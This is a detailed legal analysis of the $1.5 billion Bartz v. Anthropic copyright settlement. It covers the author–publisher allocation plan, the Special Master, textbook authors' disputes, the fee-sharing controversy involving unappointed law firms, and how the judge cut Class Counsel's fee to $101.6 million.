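Publishers are in the class because Judge Alsup included both legal and beneficial owners of the right to reproduce a book, as Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains. The publisher is usually the legal owner and the author a beneficial owner, and each co-author may have an interest as well. A publisher can have a claim even if the author never let it license the book for AI training, because the claim that survived Alsup's rulings was about downloading, which copies the book.

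The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* lists self-published authors and authors whose rights have reverted from the publisher as owners who do not have to share the money. A publisher can also be the sole owner, such as when it commissioned the book as a work for hire or bought all the rights without owing royalties.

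Authors and publishers would also have had to divide any statutory damages won at trial, because the Copyright Act allows only one award per work, no matter how many people own it.

### Equal shares per book, then a split between owners

Class Counsel filed the *Plan of Allocation and Distribution* on 22 September 2025, after Alsup asked how the money would reach the owners. Each claimed work receives an equal payment from the fund, and the plan sets out how the work's owners share it.

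For most books, including trade and university press titles, the plan's default split is half to the author and half to the publisher. Co-authors divide the authors' half equally. In the plan's example, a university press and three co-authors all accept the default for a $3,000 payment, so the press receives $1,500 and each author receives $500.

A claimant who doesn't want the default split can tick a box on the claim form, ask for a different percentage and send in the contract or other evidence. If the other owners disagree, the administrator tries to help them reach an agreement.

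Class Counsel proposed an optional split because they could not review every contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025). They chose 50/50 because many publishing contracts divide the proceeds of infringement claims equally. The Authors Guild and four other writers' groups agreed that most trade and university press contracts split them this way, as Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025) reports.

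The default 50/50 split between author and publisher was sensible with hundreds of thousands of books to pay for, and it spared many authors a search for old paperwork. But authors whose contracts entitle them to more than half may accept the default without checking.

The default split does not apply to what the plan calls Education Works, which are books from publishers that specialise in teaching materials for students and professionals. Instead, each claimant states in good faith what percentage the contract supports, and does not have to attach the contract at that stage. According to the class notice, these contracts varied so much that a default could confuse people.

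This affected a large group of authors, though its exact size is unclear. The Textbook and Academic Authors Association's page *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Case* estimates that educational and university press authors account for almost half of the listed works, but that estimate includes university press authors, who had the 50/50 default.

### The Special Master

If the owners of a book still cannot agree, the Special Master, Theodore Cheng, settles the dispute. His decision is final and cannot be appealed. Until he decides, the administrator keeps the disputed money in an interest-bearing account. Everything the two sides submit stays confidential.

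The court first provisionally approved Naomi Jane Gray, on condition that she declare her qualifications and confirm that she had no conflict (Alsup, 2025, *Order on Status Report re Changes to Class Notice and Special Master*). It appointed Cheng instead on 25 November 2025.

Scrivener's Error (2026) gives examples of disputes he might face. A publisher might claim half the payment for a book although its contract expired in 1996, or a contract might not make clear whether the publisher's share covers pirated e-books as well as print. Co-authors might disagree about how to divide their share.

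TAA and other organisations asked whether Cheng would supervise communications between authors and publishers during the claims process. Class Counsel answered in their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* that he could decide only those disputes about ownership or shares that the administrator had failed to resolve.

The plan does not explain what an author should do when a contract covers royalties but does not mention money from infringement claims. The class notice included that question, but its answer only told authors to fill in the form and ask the administrator if they needed help. How much textbook authors would receive depended largely on whether a publisher could treat the settlement like an ordinary sale and pay them only their royalty rate.

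### Unclaimed shares

Owners who do not file still receive a check if a co-owner files, but its size depends on the percentages the co-owner entered, which the non-filers cannot challenge. If they do not cash the check or otherwise claim the money within 18 months of final approval (by January 2028), it goes to the owner who filed. In the plan's example, a publisher files a claim for a book and eventually receives the author's half as well.

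Bishop argued that this rule gave publishers a financial reason to make claiming harder for authors, and she thought unclaimed money should go to the state or to charity. Class Counsel replied in their motion that it was "simply untrue" that publishers could claim authors' awards, and that the claims process had no mechanism for this. They were right that a publisher cannot collect the author's half while the author can still cash the check. But Bishop had complained about unclaimed money, and Class Counsel's own plan lets the publisher receive the author's half if it goes unclaimed.

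The rule works in both directions, so an author can also receive a publisher's uncashed share. The administrator must send at least one more check and keep trying to reach the missing owner, and publishers that share ownership must provide any contact details they have for the author. These steps should limit how much money goes from one owner to another under the rule.

Authors of Education Works who did not file a claim faced a larger risk. Kim Pawlak, TAA's executive director, warned in *Declaration of Kim Pawlak in Support of Motion to Intervene* (Pawlak, 2025) that if only one side claimed, it would receive the percentage it had asked for. A textbook publisher that claimed 90 percent could therefore keep that share if the author did nothing, even if the contract supported less. An author who cashed the check promptly would still receive only 10 percent.

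### Bishop's argument against the publishers' share

Bishop objected mainly to the assumption that publishers should share in the money at all. She argued that copyright law and book contracts entitled authors to 100 percent, and that publishers had helped design a plan that favoured them without proving that they belonged to the class. She quoted Alsup's worry that publishers were arranging a deal to "force down the throat of authors". She asked Judge Martínez-Olguín for permission to brief the question of publishers' rights. She also asked for independent lawyers to represent authors, partly because of alleged conflicts of interest among the existing lawyers.

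Her argument is too broad as a general statement of the law. The Copyright Act lets the legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right sue for infringement, and a publisher with an exclusive licence to reproduce a book is a legal owner of that right. Many publishers could therefore have sued Anthropic themselves.

But the right to sue does not determine how a publisher and an author should divide the proceeds. That depends on their contract, and some publishers may have no claim because their rights have expired or never covered the format that Anthropic copied. Bishop's argument is stronger on this point. Under the default, a publisher that files a claim starts with half, and an author who thinks the publisher deserves less has to object and find the evidence.

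She also complained that most authors would have to do this without a lawyer, while their publishers would have one. Class Counsel would not help authors against their publishers, and a Special Master rather than a federal judge would decide.

Authors could hire lawyers at their own expense, but an author disputing a 50/50 split of $3,000 could gain at most $1,500. That would pay for less than three hours' work at $550 an hour, the lowest rate Class Counsel charged in this case. Class Counsel could hardly take authors' side against publishers, who are also class members. Authors therefore had no lawyer in these disputes, which left them at a disadvantage.

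In their motion, Class Counsel stressed that the default was optional and that all three lead plaintiffs were authors. A working group with representatives of both authors and publishers had helped develop the plan. George Burton had called the distribution biased "in favor of the Publisher". Class Counsel similarly replied to him and to James Sills that any claimant could insist on the terms of the contract.

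This is a good answer to the objection that the plan forces authors to give up half. It is less useful to an author who cannot find the contract, and Class Counsel did not address the lack of legal help.

### The Special Master's background and authors' agents

In her original letter, Bishop also objected that the Special Master had built his career representing publishers, according to Authors Alliance. Class Counsel replied that the court had found no conflict after reading the Special Master's detailed declaration.

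The declaration helps to show that Cheng has no disqualifying ties to the people whose disputes he decides, but not whether years of work for one side of an industry have shaped his views. However, the job requires someone who understands publishing contracts, and most lawyers who do have worked for authors or publishers. Bishop's concern is more serious than it would be in an ordinary court because the submissions are confidential and nobody can appeal.

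Martínez-Olguín also recorded a complaint that the dispute process left out authors' agents. Agents often negotiate publishing contracts and keep copies, so they could help an author who has neither a lawyer nor the paperwork. The plan does not prevent authors from asking their agents for help, but it gives agents no formal role.

### What the judge did not answer

Judge Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found the plan fair and adequate in her July ruling. She answered the complaint about agents only by defending Cheng's appointment, which does not explain why the plan left agents out.

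The judge did not discuss whether publishers were entitled to share in the money, whether authors needed lawyers in disputes with publishers, or whether a publisher should receive an author's uncashed share. She did not have to answer Bishop, who was outside the class. But Rule 23 separately required the judge to consider whether the settlement treated class members equitably relative to each other, and an author and a publisher who own rights to the same book are both class members.

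She found that the settlement treats class members fairly, in a single clause near the end of the order. Alsup had reached the same view at preliminary approval, reasoning that each work received the same award. Equal awards show that owners of different books are treated alike, but not that the author and publisher of a single book are treated fairly.

The judge counted only two objections to the plan, from Bishop and Ruden. She listed Burton's and Sills's filings under other headings, although Class Counsel had treated both as criticisms of the distribution and answered them on the merits.

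### Sills's book and the royalty rate

Authors Alliance reported that Elsevier, a large academic publisher, had proposed to keep 88 percent of the payment for one of Sills's books and leave him 12 percent.

Sage Publishing, another academic publisher, similarly told its authors by email that their share should match their royalty rate, which it gave as 10 percent, according to Publishers Weekly's *Sage Publishing Agrees to Send New Email to Authors*.

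| Split of a $3,000 payment | Publisher | Author |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 default | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 88/12, as Elsevier proposed to Sills | $2,640 | $360 |
| 90/10, as Sage told its authors | $2,700 | $300 |

Elsevier's proposal would have given Sills $1,140 less than an equal split. As Authors Alliance cautioned, his case does not show how common such terms are. The Sage email makes it less likely that his case was an exception, but two publishers are too few to show what textbook authors usually receive.

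A royalty rate is a questionable guide to dividing this money. A publisher's larger share of a textbook's price has to cover editing, printing and distribution, but a settlement payment involves no such costs apart from the work of claiming it. A publisher could reply that it paid to develop the book and that the royalty clause is the best evidence of what the two sides agreed. The right split may differ from one contract to another.

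No judge ruled on the question in the Sage dispute. TAA asked to intervene on 22 December 2025, complaining that Sage had told authors to claim a particular percentage and had suggested that doing otherwise might delay their payment. TAA withdrew its motion after Sage agreed to send a corrective email (TAA, 2026).

### Complaints in autumn 2026

The disputes became easier to see after final approval. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) announced that by 4 September the administrator would send every claimant a form listing their percentage share of each work, which they would have 30 days to contest. According to Authors Guild guidance, the notices also showed who else had claimed and how much they claimed, and the 30-day period was later extended to 60 days.

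TAA's *Next Steps in Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2026) advised authors who disagreed with a publisher's figure to upload their contract, negotiate with the publisher and, if that failed, ask for the Special Master. Anyone without a publisher's contact details could request them from the administrator.

In *Anthropic Settlement*, Shelley Powers (2026) wrote that the settlement website still listed seven of her books as disputed although she and her publisher had agreed on the split. She could not see what changes other claimants had made, and she did not have contact information for all of them. A company she did not recognise had claimed to be the publisher of another book.

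Powers wrote to the administrator on 1 October and threatened to go to the court. Its chief executive, Jennifer Keough, replied three days later with all the information Powers had asked for. Several of the books had moved from disputed to agreed. Powers's experience points to poor record-keeping and communication more than to bias towards publishers, since her own publisher had also been unable to follow what was happening.

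TAA put wider complaints to the judge in a letter filed on 27 October. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026) summarises Pawlak's account, which drew on about three dozen claimants who had asked for help. She wrote that many authors had missed the September email. The email said they had 30 days to act, although Class Counsel had told TAA that they had at least 60. She also wrote that authors did not know how to preserve a claim or get it to the Special Master, and that the website produced errors, lost their changes and could not save unfinished work.

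Pawlak also reported that some publishers were claiming 85 to 95 percent of the payment for a textbook. That would leave the author $150 to $450 of a $3,000 payment. Many of the authors did not have their contracts and could not afford a lawyer. She asked the judge to ensure that nobody lost a claim through a technical mistake and that authors received clear instructions for reaching the Special Master.

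Her letter supports much of what Bishop had predicted about authors facing publishers without help. It is weaker evidence of how many authors were affected, because people who ask an association for help are more likely than others to have a problem. By March, class members had filed nearly 100,000 claims. The judge had not ruled on the letter when PayAuthors summarised it.

Some of the pressure on authors eased without a ruling when Macmillan told its authors on 23 October that it was changing its claims on educational works to 50 percent, according to TAA's *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works*. The publisher cited the "unique nature of this particular case" and a wish to reduce its administrative burden. The decision did not bind other publishers, but it suggests that an equal split was workable for at least some textbooks, despite the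 varied contracts that had led Class Counsel to leave textbooks out of the default.

The parties had agreed that same day to update the settlement website and its FAQ. On 13 November the administrator emailed claimants again, giving them a week to check which books should be in the first payment. TAA told authors in its *Good News Update* that the administrator would turn to disputed claims after Thanksgiving (26 November) and would email them about the next steps. The Authors Guild, in its *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), expected the first payments that week, so authors still disputing a percentage faced a longer wait than those who had accepted one.

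## Fee-sharing with law firms the court had not appointed

Law firms speaking for publishers and for authors helped Class Counsel work out how to divide each payment. On 3 December 2025 Class Counsel asked the court for $300 million in fees, 20 percent of the $1.5 billion settlement fund, to be shared with three of those firms. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, the two firms Judge Alsup had appointed, would receive $225 million. The other $75 million, about $155 for each listed work, would go to Edelson, Oppenheim + Zebrak and Cowan DeBaets Abrahams & Sheppard, which he had not appointed.

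Anthropic objected to the request on 17 December, arguing that there was "scant justification" for the $75 million, although a lower fee would not save it any money (Lidgett, *Nonclass Attys' $75M Fee Request Too High, Anthropic Says*, 2025). Alsup was days from taking inactive status and would not decide the request himself. On 23 December he left his successor an eleven-page memorandum criticizing it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order*, 2025).

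### How the other firms joined the case

The plaintiffs first proposed classes that included authors but not publishers. Alsup suggested including every owner of the right to reproduce a book, and Class Counsel helped refine the wording. He recalled "no inkling" that Class Counsel were unwilling or unable to represent both authors and publishers. When he certified the class in July 2025, he did not appoint Cowan DeBaets, which Class Counsel had named as "Additional Counsel for the Class" in a footnote and a signature block.

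Shortly before the settlement, Class Counsel filed a notice of "association" with two firms, Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak. Both later signed the settlement agreement, though Alsup admitted he had not noticed their signatures at the time. Cowan DeBaets reappeared in September alongside a sixth firm, Fairmark Partners. Class Counsel's draft notice to the class would have introduced all six firms as "The Lawyers Representing You".

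| Lawyers | Role, as Class Counsel described it | Payment sought in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser | Class Counsel | $225 million |
| Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak | Publishers' Coordination Counsel | Part of the $75 million |
| Cowan DeBaets | Authors' Coordination Counsel | Part of the $75 million |
| Fairmark Partners | Authors' Coordination Counsel | None disclosed |
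| Samuel Issacharoff, law professor at New York University | Associated lawyer | Fees for his hours |
| Archstone Law Group and Slarskey | Lawyers for TAA, the textbook authors' association | $137,431.40 from any fee awarded |

Alsup challenged the arrangement at the first approval hearing, on 8 September. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Judge Blasts $1.5 Billion AI Copyright Settlement* (2025) quotes him as saying he had "an uneasy feeling about hangers on". He told Class Counsel that "not one penny" would go to any other lawyer. Justin Nelson of Susman Godfrey replied that the other firms had kept publishers "in the tent", and asked to return to the matter later. Alsup said that he would "probably never" pay them from the fund and that they were working at their own risk. Class Counsel removed the four extra firms from the next draft of the notice.

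### What Alsup found

The court record supported several of Alsup's criticisms. None of the three firms had formally applied to represent the class, and he had not checked any of them for conflicts of interest. He also had no chance to keep them from duplicating Class Counsel's work or to judge whether they added anything. He thought Class Counsel could and should have done most of the three firms' work themselves.

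He also objected to how Class Counsel had presented the request. They asked for a "20% fee to Class Counsel" at a multiplier of 9.32, meaning 9.32 times the ordinary value of the hours worked. Readers had to work out from the supporting declarations that the two appointed firms wanted 15 percent, at a multiplier of about 8, and that three other firms wanted the other 5 percent, at multipliers of about 11, 14 and 96. At a multiplier of 96, an hour normally billed at $1,000 would have earned $96,000. The Harvard law professor whom Class Counsel had hired as an expert also attributed the whole sum to them, writing in *Declaration of William B. Rubenstein* that "Class Counsel seek a fee of $300 million" (Rubenstein, 2025).

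Alsup said he first learned of the agreement to split fees from this request. In September he had asked in writing whether anyone was paying, or expected to pay, any lawyer for work on the case. Class Counsel answered that they would receive only what the court awarded on a fee petition, and that "the same applies" to the other lawyers on their side. Alsup complained that they had not mentioned a percentage split or a larger fee request to cover it.

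Alsup's complaint is fair with regard to the terms. But the September answer suggested that the other firms hoped for a court award, and Nelson had said as much at the hearing. He therefore had reason to expect a request, though not one for $75 million.

The notice told class members that their appointed lawyers would seek a fee, but not that other firms would ask for an additional amount equal to a third of that fee. According to Bricker Graydon's *Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants* (2026), the notice did mention a possible fee of 25 percent, or $375 million. Members therefore knew that lawyers might take more than $300 million, but not that some of it might go to firms working with the publishers' trade association. An author might have wanted to know that before accepting an equal split with a publisher.

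### What he suspected

Alsup saw a "high risk" that Class Counsel had invented or would invent work to justify paying the three firms. He also saw "a genuine danger" that Class Counsel had promised them far more than their normal rates in return for persuading publishers and authors to support the settlement. Anthropic could cancel the deal if too many owners opted out, so support from large publishers was valuable to everyone who stood to be paid.

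He cited no document or witness showing such a promise. The multipliers made his suspicion reasonable, because the firms' hours alone could not explain the money. But lawyers who work for a share of the recovery often agree on percentages in advance, so a firm that works few hours can have a very high multiplier without having been paid for its influence.

Alsup also worried about unequal treatment. Publishers who want their own lawyers normally pay them. If the fund paid instead, authors would bear part of the cost of the publishers' lawyers. He also did not know whether Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak would give publishers some of their fee as a reward for staying in the class.

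In September, Class Counsel had said the publishers' lawyers were receiving nothing from publishers or their trade association, which made it less likely that the firms would be paid twice. It also meant that if the court granted the fee request, the settlement fund, rather than the publishers, would pay for the publishers' lawyers.

The payment to Archstone and Slarskey raised the same problem on the authors' side. In *Declaration of David N. Slarskey in Support of Motion to Intervene*, Slarskey (2025) said TAA had asked him on 14 September to represent it in the settlement negotiations. Class Counsel had told the court that month that TAA would receive no compensation. Paying TAA's lawyers would not strictly have broken that assurance, but it would have covered TAA's legal bill.

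### Orders and recommendations

Alsup gave the firms until noon on 30 December to file sworn declarations on the public docket. He said class members were entitled to know about fee-sharing before they decided whether to object or opt out. He ordered the firms to do four things:

- disclose every agreement to share fees in this case, or in any other class action involving a party or class member, with its date, its terms and the people who made it;
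- disclose every proposal to share such fees, whether they had made or received it, including spoken and implied terms;
- disclose any arrangement, made or proposed, that would give one class member a "sweeter recovery" than others;
- preserve all emails, messages and other written material on these subjects.

Five firms had to respond, according to Maatman and Donoho (2025) in *California Federal Court Orders Disclosure Of Side Deals In Connection With Class*. The third demand came after a Canadian publisher's lawyer approached Anthropic about better terms earlier that month. Alsup replied that the publisher could opt out but could not "seek a sweeter deal than other class members", as Eslinger (2025) reported in *Anthropic Judge Rebuffs Bid For 'Sweeter' Part Of $1.5B Deal*.

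Alsup also wrote that the next judge "might consider" having Harold McElhinny, already the special master for disputes over evidence, or another independent lawyer investigate the fee requests. He recommended later deadlines for objecting and opting out, so that class members could first learn about the problems he had described.

The court eventually moved the deadline to 9 February, 41 days after the declarations were due. But the extra time could help only people who knew there was something new to read, and Lea Bishop told the court in April that class members had received no notice of the memorandum.

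Martínez-Olguín does not appear to have ordered an investigation. In January she kept the fee request on her calendar for April and terminated all other pending motions, according to Scrivener's Error. In her final ruling, she relies on Alsup's memorandum but mentions no investigator, report or findings.

### The declarations and the firms' defence

Class Counsel and the other firms filed their declarations on 30 December, in eight docket entries. Two weeks later, a *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) introduced the case to Martínez-Olguín. In it, Class Counsel used some of the declarations to defend the firms' work but did not tell her what fee agreements or proposals the firms had disclosed.

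They explained that they had invited Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak to represent the publishers whom Alsup had added to the class. The Association of American Publishers, the main US trade body, supported the choice. At Class Counsel's request, the two firms helped publishers assemble the Works List and prepared two outside witnesses for trial. They also helped secure the settlement, partly because of "the publishers' bargaining power".

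After the settlement, the firms held six meetings for about 800 publishing representatives. They persuaded publishers to supply contact details for more than 750,000 authors and other possible owners of nearly 320,000 works. Class Counsel said Cowan DeBaets had acted for the plaintiffs since the start of the case and helped with older books.

The firms also relied on Alsup's decision to let the publishers' out-of-state lawyers appear in his court, and the fee petition said that the notice of association had given them a "mandate" to serve the class. Alsup rejected this reasoning: "A law firm cannot appoint itself class counsel by showing up." Permission to appear lets a lawyer file papers and speak in court, but under Rule 23 only the judge can appoint class counsel.

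The contact details are the best evidence that the firms helped ordinary class members. The details covered about two-thirds of the listed works, and without them the administrator might have missed many authors. This makes it hard to argue that the firms invented all of their work, but it does not show that the work was worth $75 million or that Class Counsel couldn't have done it.

Even if the firms did useful work, it is still unclear whom they were serving. Class Counsel said they had invited the publishers' lawyers, but Cader (2026), in *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, described those lawyers as "brought in by publishers". Alsup wrote that he still did not know on whose behalf they had signed the settlement agreement.

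Anthropic declined to endorse any description of the additional firms in the joint statement. It said it had limited dealings with them during settlement talks and almost none otherwise. The firms could still have done a good deal of work that Anthropic did not see and so could not confirm.

In March 2026, Class Counsel stopped defending the $75 million, reduced their request to $187.5 million for their own work, and no longer contested the court's resistance to paying firms it had not appointed, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters.

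### The objection to Class Counsel

Bishop used the memorandum to argue that Class Counsel could not adequately represent authors. In her April filing, she alleged that publishers had "corrupted the settlement process" through a secret fee-sharing arrangement with Class Counsel. She wanted independent lawyers for authors, and she wanted Martínez-Olguín to suspend Class Counsel from representing authors during an investigation.

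Bishop went further than Alsup. He had described a fee agreement between law firms, not between Class Counsel and publishers, and had only suspected that its purpose was to win support for the settlement. He suggested that his successor consider an inquiry into the fee requests. Building on that, Bishop recommended an "ethics investigation" before the judge approved anything.

She also presented Alsup's remark about forcing a deal "down the throat of authors" as evidence that he had turned against the settlement by December. But the memorandum only quoted the remark, which he had made on 8 September, and he gave preliminary approval seventeen days after making it.

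But Bishop had identified a real problem, because the same lawyers had to represent authors and publishers while the two groups negotiated over shares of the same money. If Class Counsel had agreed to split their fees with the publishers' lawyers, they had a financial tie to one side's representatives. They had a similar tie to Cowan DeBaets on the authors' side, which makes a simple bias towards publishers less likely. All the lawyers could still have shared an interest in getting the deal approved quickly.

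Suspending Class Counsel shortly before the approval hearing would have been a drastic response to an unproven suspicion, and would have removed the lawyers who knew the case best. The judge could have ordered an investigation without suspending anyone.

### Whether the new judge was told

Bishop accused Class Counsel of hiding the memorandum from Martínez-Olguín by leaving it out of both their January report and their March motion for approval, while quoting Alsup's earlier praise.

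She was wrong about January, because Class Counsel did mention Alsup's memorandum to the judge in the joint statement. In a single sentence, they said that he had "issued a statement regarding the fee request" and had asked for declarations, and they gave the docket number. They did not say that he opposed any payment to the three firms, questioned Class Counsel's own conduct, or had suggested an investigation. The judge was new to the case, and the sentence gave her little reason to read the memorandum.

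In the March motion, which Bishop said never cited the memorandum, Class Counsel quoted Alsup as saying, "I don't see how you can get a better deal." He said this on 25 November, four weeks before the memorandum, and did not withdraw it there. His criticism in December concerned the lawyers rather than the $1.5 billion. Class Counsel could therefore legitimately quote his praise for the deal, but they should also have addressed his doubts about them when they asked the judge to find that they had represented the class adequately.

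Martínez-Olguín probably knew what had been omitted. By March, both judges had raised concerns about the fee request, according to PYMNTS. Bishop's filing also directed her to the memorandum, and she cited it in her July ruling.

### The July ruling

Judge Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Class Counsel had "fairly and adequately" represented the class and would continue to do so. She named Ruden, Smith, Chase and Pinder as examples of objectors who had argued otherwise, and ruled that their objections lacked merit. She did not name Bishop in that passage.

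The judge promised to address these objections "in more detail" later in the order. The later part covers notice, the Works List, the payment, the distribution plan and other complaints, but not whether Class Counsel had a conflict of interest.

She cited the memorandum in a footnote to her decision on fees. There she refused to pay anything to lawyers the court had not appointed, "for the reasons previously explained by the Court", and treated objections to paying them as moot. She did not say whether she shared Alsup's suspicions or only his view that the firms had never been authorised to act for the class.

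Martínez-Olguín took both her description of Class Counsel as "excellent" and her finding of no collusion from Alsup's October 2025 opinion. Alsup wrote that opinion before he had seen the fee request, and by December he was questioning whether Class Counsel had done their work "the right way". Martínez-Olguín did not explain why his earlier assessment should still stand.

She could have defended her conclusion on the grounds that Class Counsel had obtained a very large settlement after extensive discovery and that Alsup had not found that they traded away anything belonging to authors. Refusing to pay the three firms also kept their $75 million in the fund. But the refusal came ten months after the negotiations over the distribution plan, so it could not show whether the prospect of payment had influenced those negotiations. The declarations might have helped, but she did not mention them.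 Rule 23 also required her to consider side agreements connected with the settlement, and she did not say whether the fee-sharing agreement was one.

It is also unclear whether Class Counsel may share their award with firms the court had not appointed. According to Judge Alsup, the firms had agreed to split "all fees awarded" in fixed percentages, and he would have forbidden any such payment. Judge Martínez-Olguín adopted his reasons but did not explicitly ban the payments. Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak have since appealed.

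The judge gave even less explanation for refusing to reimburse $340,000 that unappointed lawyers had contributed to the lawsuit's costs. Class Counsel had asked for $2,975,197.46 in past expenses, and she allowed the remaining $2,635,197.46 as the kind of costs that paying clients normally cover. Her only stated reason for excluding the $340,000 was that the court had not appointed the lawyers, and she did not identify any improper expense that the money had paid for. Alsup's concerns about inflated fees and invented work apply less obviously to money the firms had already spent. If the money went to experts or filing fees, the class benefited without paying for it.

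## How lawyers' fees, costs and lead plaintiffs' awards were set

After Class Counsel stopped asking for money for the other firms, four requests remained: their own fee, their past expenses, a reserve for future costs and an award for each lead plaintiff. Judge Martínez-Olguín reduced three of them. The money would come out of the $1.5 billion fund, and any amount the judge refused would stay there for authors and publishers.

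| Item | Requested, March 2026 | Allowed, July 2026 | Allowed amount per listed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class Counsel's fee | $187,500,000 | $101,561,111 | $210.51 |
| Past expenses | $2,975,197.46 | $2,635,197.46 | $5.46 |
| Reserve for future costs | $18,220,000 | Up to $18,220,000 | Up to $37.77 |
| Lead plaintiffs' awards | $150,000 | $45,000 | $0.09 |

Almost all of the saving came from cutting the lawyers' fee. That cut was worth about $178 for each of the 482,460 listed works, or $89 to an author who splits the payment equally with a publisher.

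### Two ways to set a fee

A judge can award the lawyers a percentage of the fund. The Ninth Circuit uses a benchmark of 25 percent and expects a judge who departs from it to explain why.

The other method starts from the lodestar, the number of hours the lawyers reasonably worked multiplied by reasonable hourly rates. The judge can then apply a multiplier to reflect the benefit to the class, which matters most, as well as the quality of the work, the difficulty and novelty of the case, and the risk that the lawyers would never be paid.

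Judges may choose either method if the result is reasonable. The Ninth Circuit encourages them to check the result against the other method but does not require it.

A percentage fee rewards lawyers for getting more for their clients, rather than for working more hours as hourly pay does. But in very large settlements, often called megafunds, it can be out of proportion to the work. Under the *Bartz* agreement, for example, 10,000 works beyond the first 500,000 would have added $30 million to the fund and $7.5 million to a 25 percent fee, although matching those works to their registrations would have taken the lawyers little more time.

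In *In re Bluetooth Headset* (2011), the Ninth Circuit told judges to set a fee award below 25 percent or use the lodestar instead when 25 percent of a megafund would give lawyers a windfall given their hours.

### How the judge reached $101.6 million

Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser had worked 22,490.6 hours by 1 December 2025 and expected to work another 11,891 by February 2027, for a total of 34,381.6. Their rates ranged from $550 to $2,250 an hour. The lodestar, which is the hours multiplied by the hourly rates, came to $27,082,963, an average of about $788 an hour. Judge Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the hours and rates as reasonable.

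The next table measures each proposed fee against that lodestar.

| Fee | Amount | Share of fund | Multiplier | Approximate pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum given in the class notice | $375 million | 25% | 13.85 | $10,910 |
| Class Counsel's part of the December 2025 request | $225 million | 15% | 8.31 | $6,540 |
| Request of March 2026 | $187.5 million | 12.5% | 6.92 | $5,450 |
| Award | $101.6 million | 6.8% | 3.75 | $2,950 |
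| Lodestar alone | $27.1 million | 1.8% | 1 | $790 |

In their March *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, Class Counsel drafted a finding that a lodestar check was "unnecessary" and another that a multiplier of 6.92 was acceptable if the judge did check.

Martínez-Olguín decided that a multiplier of 6.92 would be a windfall and switched to the lodestar method. She multiplied the lodestar of $27,082,963 by 3.75 to get a fee of $101,561,111, then confirmed that this fee, nearly 6.8 percent of the settlement fund, was reasonable for a fund that large. She compared it with a list of earlier awards in *Vizcaino v. Microsoft* (2002), but those ranged from 2.8 to 40 percent, so almost any fee would have passed that check.

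She gave reasons for a high multiplier but did not explain why it should be 3.75 instead of 3 or 4. Each 0.1 of the multiplier was worth $2.7 million.

She also applied the full multiplier to work the lawyers had not yet done. More than a third of the hours she credited were for work after 1 December 2025, when the settlement already had preliminary approval. Time spent helping claimants in 2026 therefore earned the same multiplier as time spent in 2024, when the case might have paid nothing.

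According to Authors Alliance, Class Counsel said at the May hearing that their lodestar to date was about $22 million. If the judge had applied the 3.75 multiplier only to that amount and paid ordinary rates for the remaining $5 million of work, the fee would have been about $14 million lower. Counting future hours is not unusual, and it made the requested multiplier look smaller than it would have on past work alone. But the risk of going unpaid, one of the main reasons for a multiplier, was much lower by then.

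### Whether the lawyers' work made the fund so large

Anthropic had objected to the first fee request in December. It took no position on the exact amount but suggested that the lodestar might be a better basis for the fees than a percentage of the settlement, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic objects to attorneys' fees for Non-Class Counsel* (2025). It argued that the $1.5 billion was due more to the number of works on the list than to the lawyers' efforts.

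Judge Alsup took the same view in his December memorandum for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Even "assuming the best of class counsel", he wrote, $225 million would "bust all belief" in a "gigafund" case. He thought the recovery was overwhelmingly due to the size of the class.

Class Counsel replied in their *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys' Fees* (2026) that the class was large because of their work. They said their original complaint had concerned Books3, a much smaller collection. Anthropic at first tried to limit the evidence it handed over to its commercially released models. It produced the millions of files from LibGen and PiLiMi only after the lawyers had asked the court to compel disclosure. The lawyers then built the Works List from those files. Varona (2026) reported in *Authors' Attys Call Anthropic's $1.5B IP Deal Their 'Creation'*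 that they told the judge at the May hearing that the settlement was "the creation of class counsel".

This is a good answer to Anthropic. The certified class did not cover Books3, so there would have been no settlement of this size if the lawyers had not later found the two larger collections. But the amount still depended heavily on how many registered books Anthropic had happened to download. If the company had downloaded half as many, the fund would probably have been far smaller for nearly the same legal work.

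Martínez-Olguín wrote in a footnote that uncovering the full extent of the misconduct was what she would expect of "any adequate class counsel", and that it did not make the requested fee any less of a windfall. This follows from the *Bluetooth* test, which compares the fee with the hours worked, so lawyers can receive too much of a large fund even if they are responsible for it. Her comment is still a little harsh on lawyers who had found millions of files that nobody outside Anthropic knew it had.

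### Fees in comparable cases

At the hearing, Martínez-Olguín asked Class Counsel for the three best Ninth Circuit cases supporting a fee of this size. Authors Alliance reports that they relied on the claims rate, the result for the class, the work on the list, the discovery of the piracy and the untested state of the law. It names no cases in its account of their answer.

Her question concerned a weak point in their written argument. The highest multipliers in their March brief came from courts outside the Ninth Circuit: 8.3 in a Massachusetts case, and 8.5 and 15.6 in two Pennsylvania cases. The only multiplier above 5 that they cited from within the circuit was the 5.5 that Alsup had awarded to Lieff Cabraser in *Gutierrez v. Wells Fargo* (2015), a case Anthropic had cited against them.

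Class Counsel had much better precedents for the percentage. Judges had awarded more than 12.5 percent in three other cases with funds of over $1 billion: 28.6 percent of $1.08 billion in a case about flat-panel screens, 33 percent of $1.51 billion in one about genetically modified corn, and 20 percent of $1.976 billion in a settlement with college athletes.

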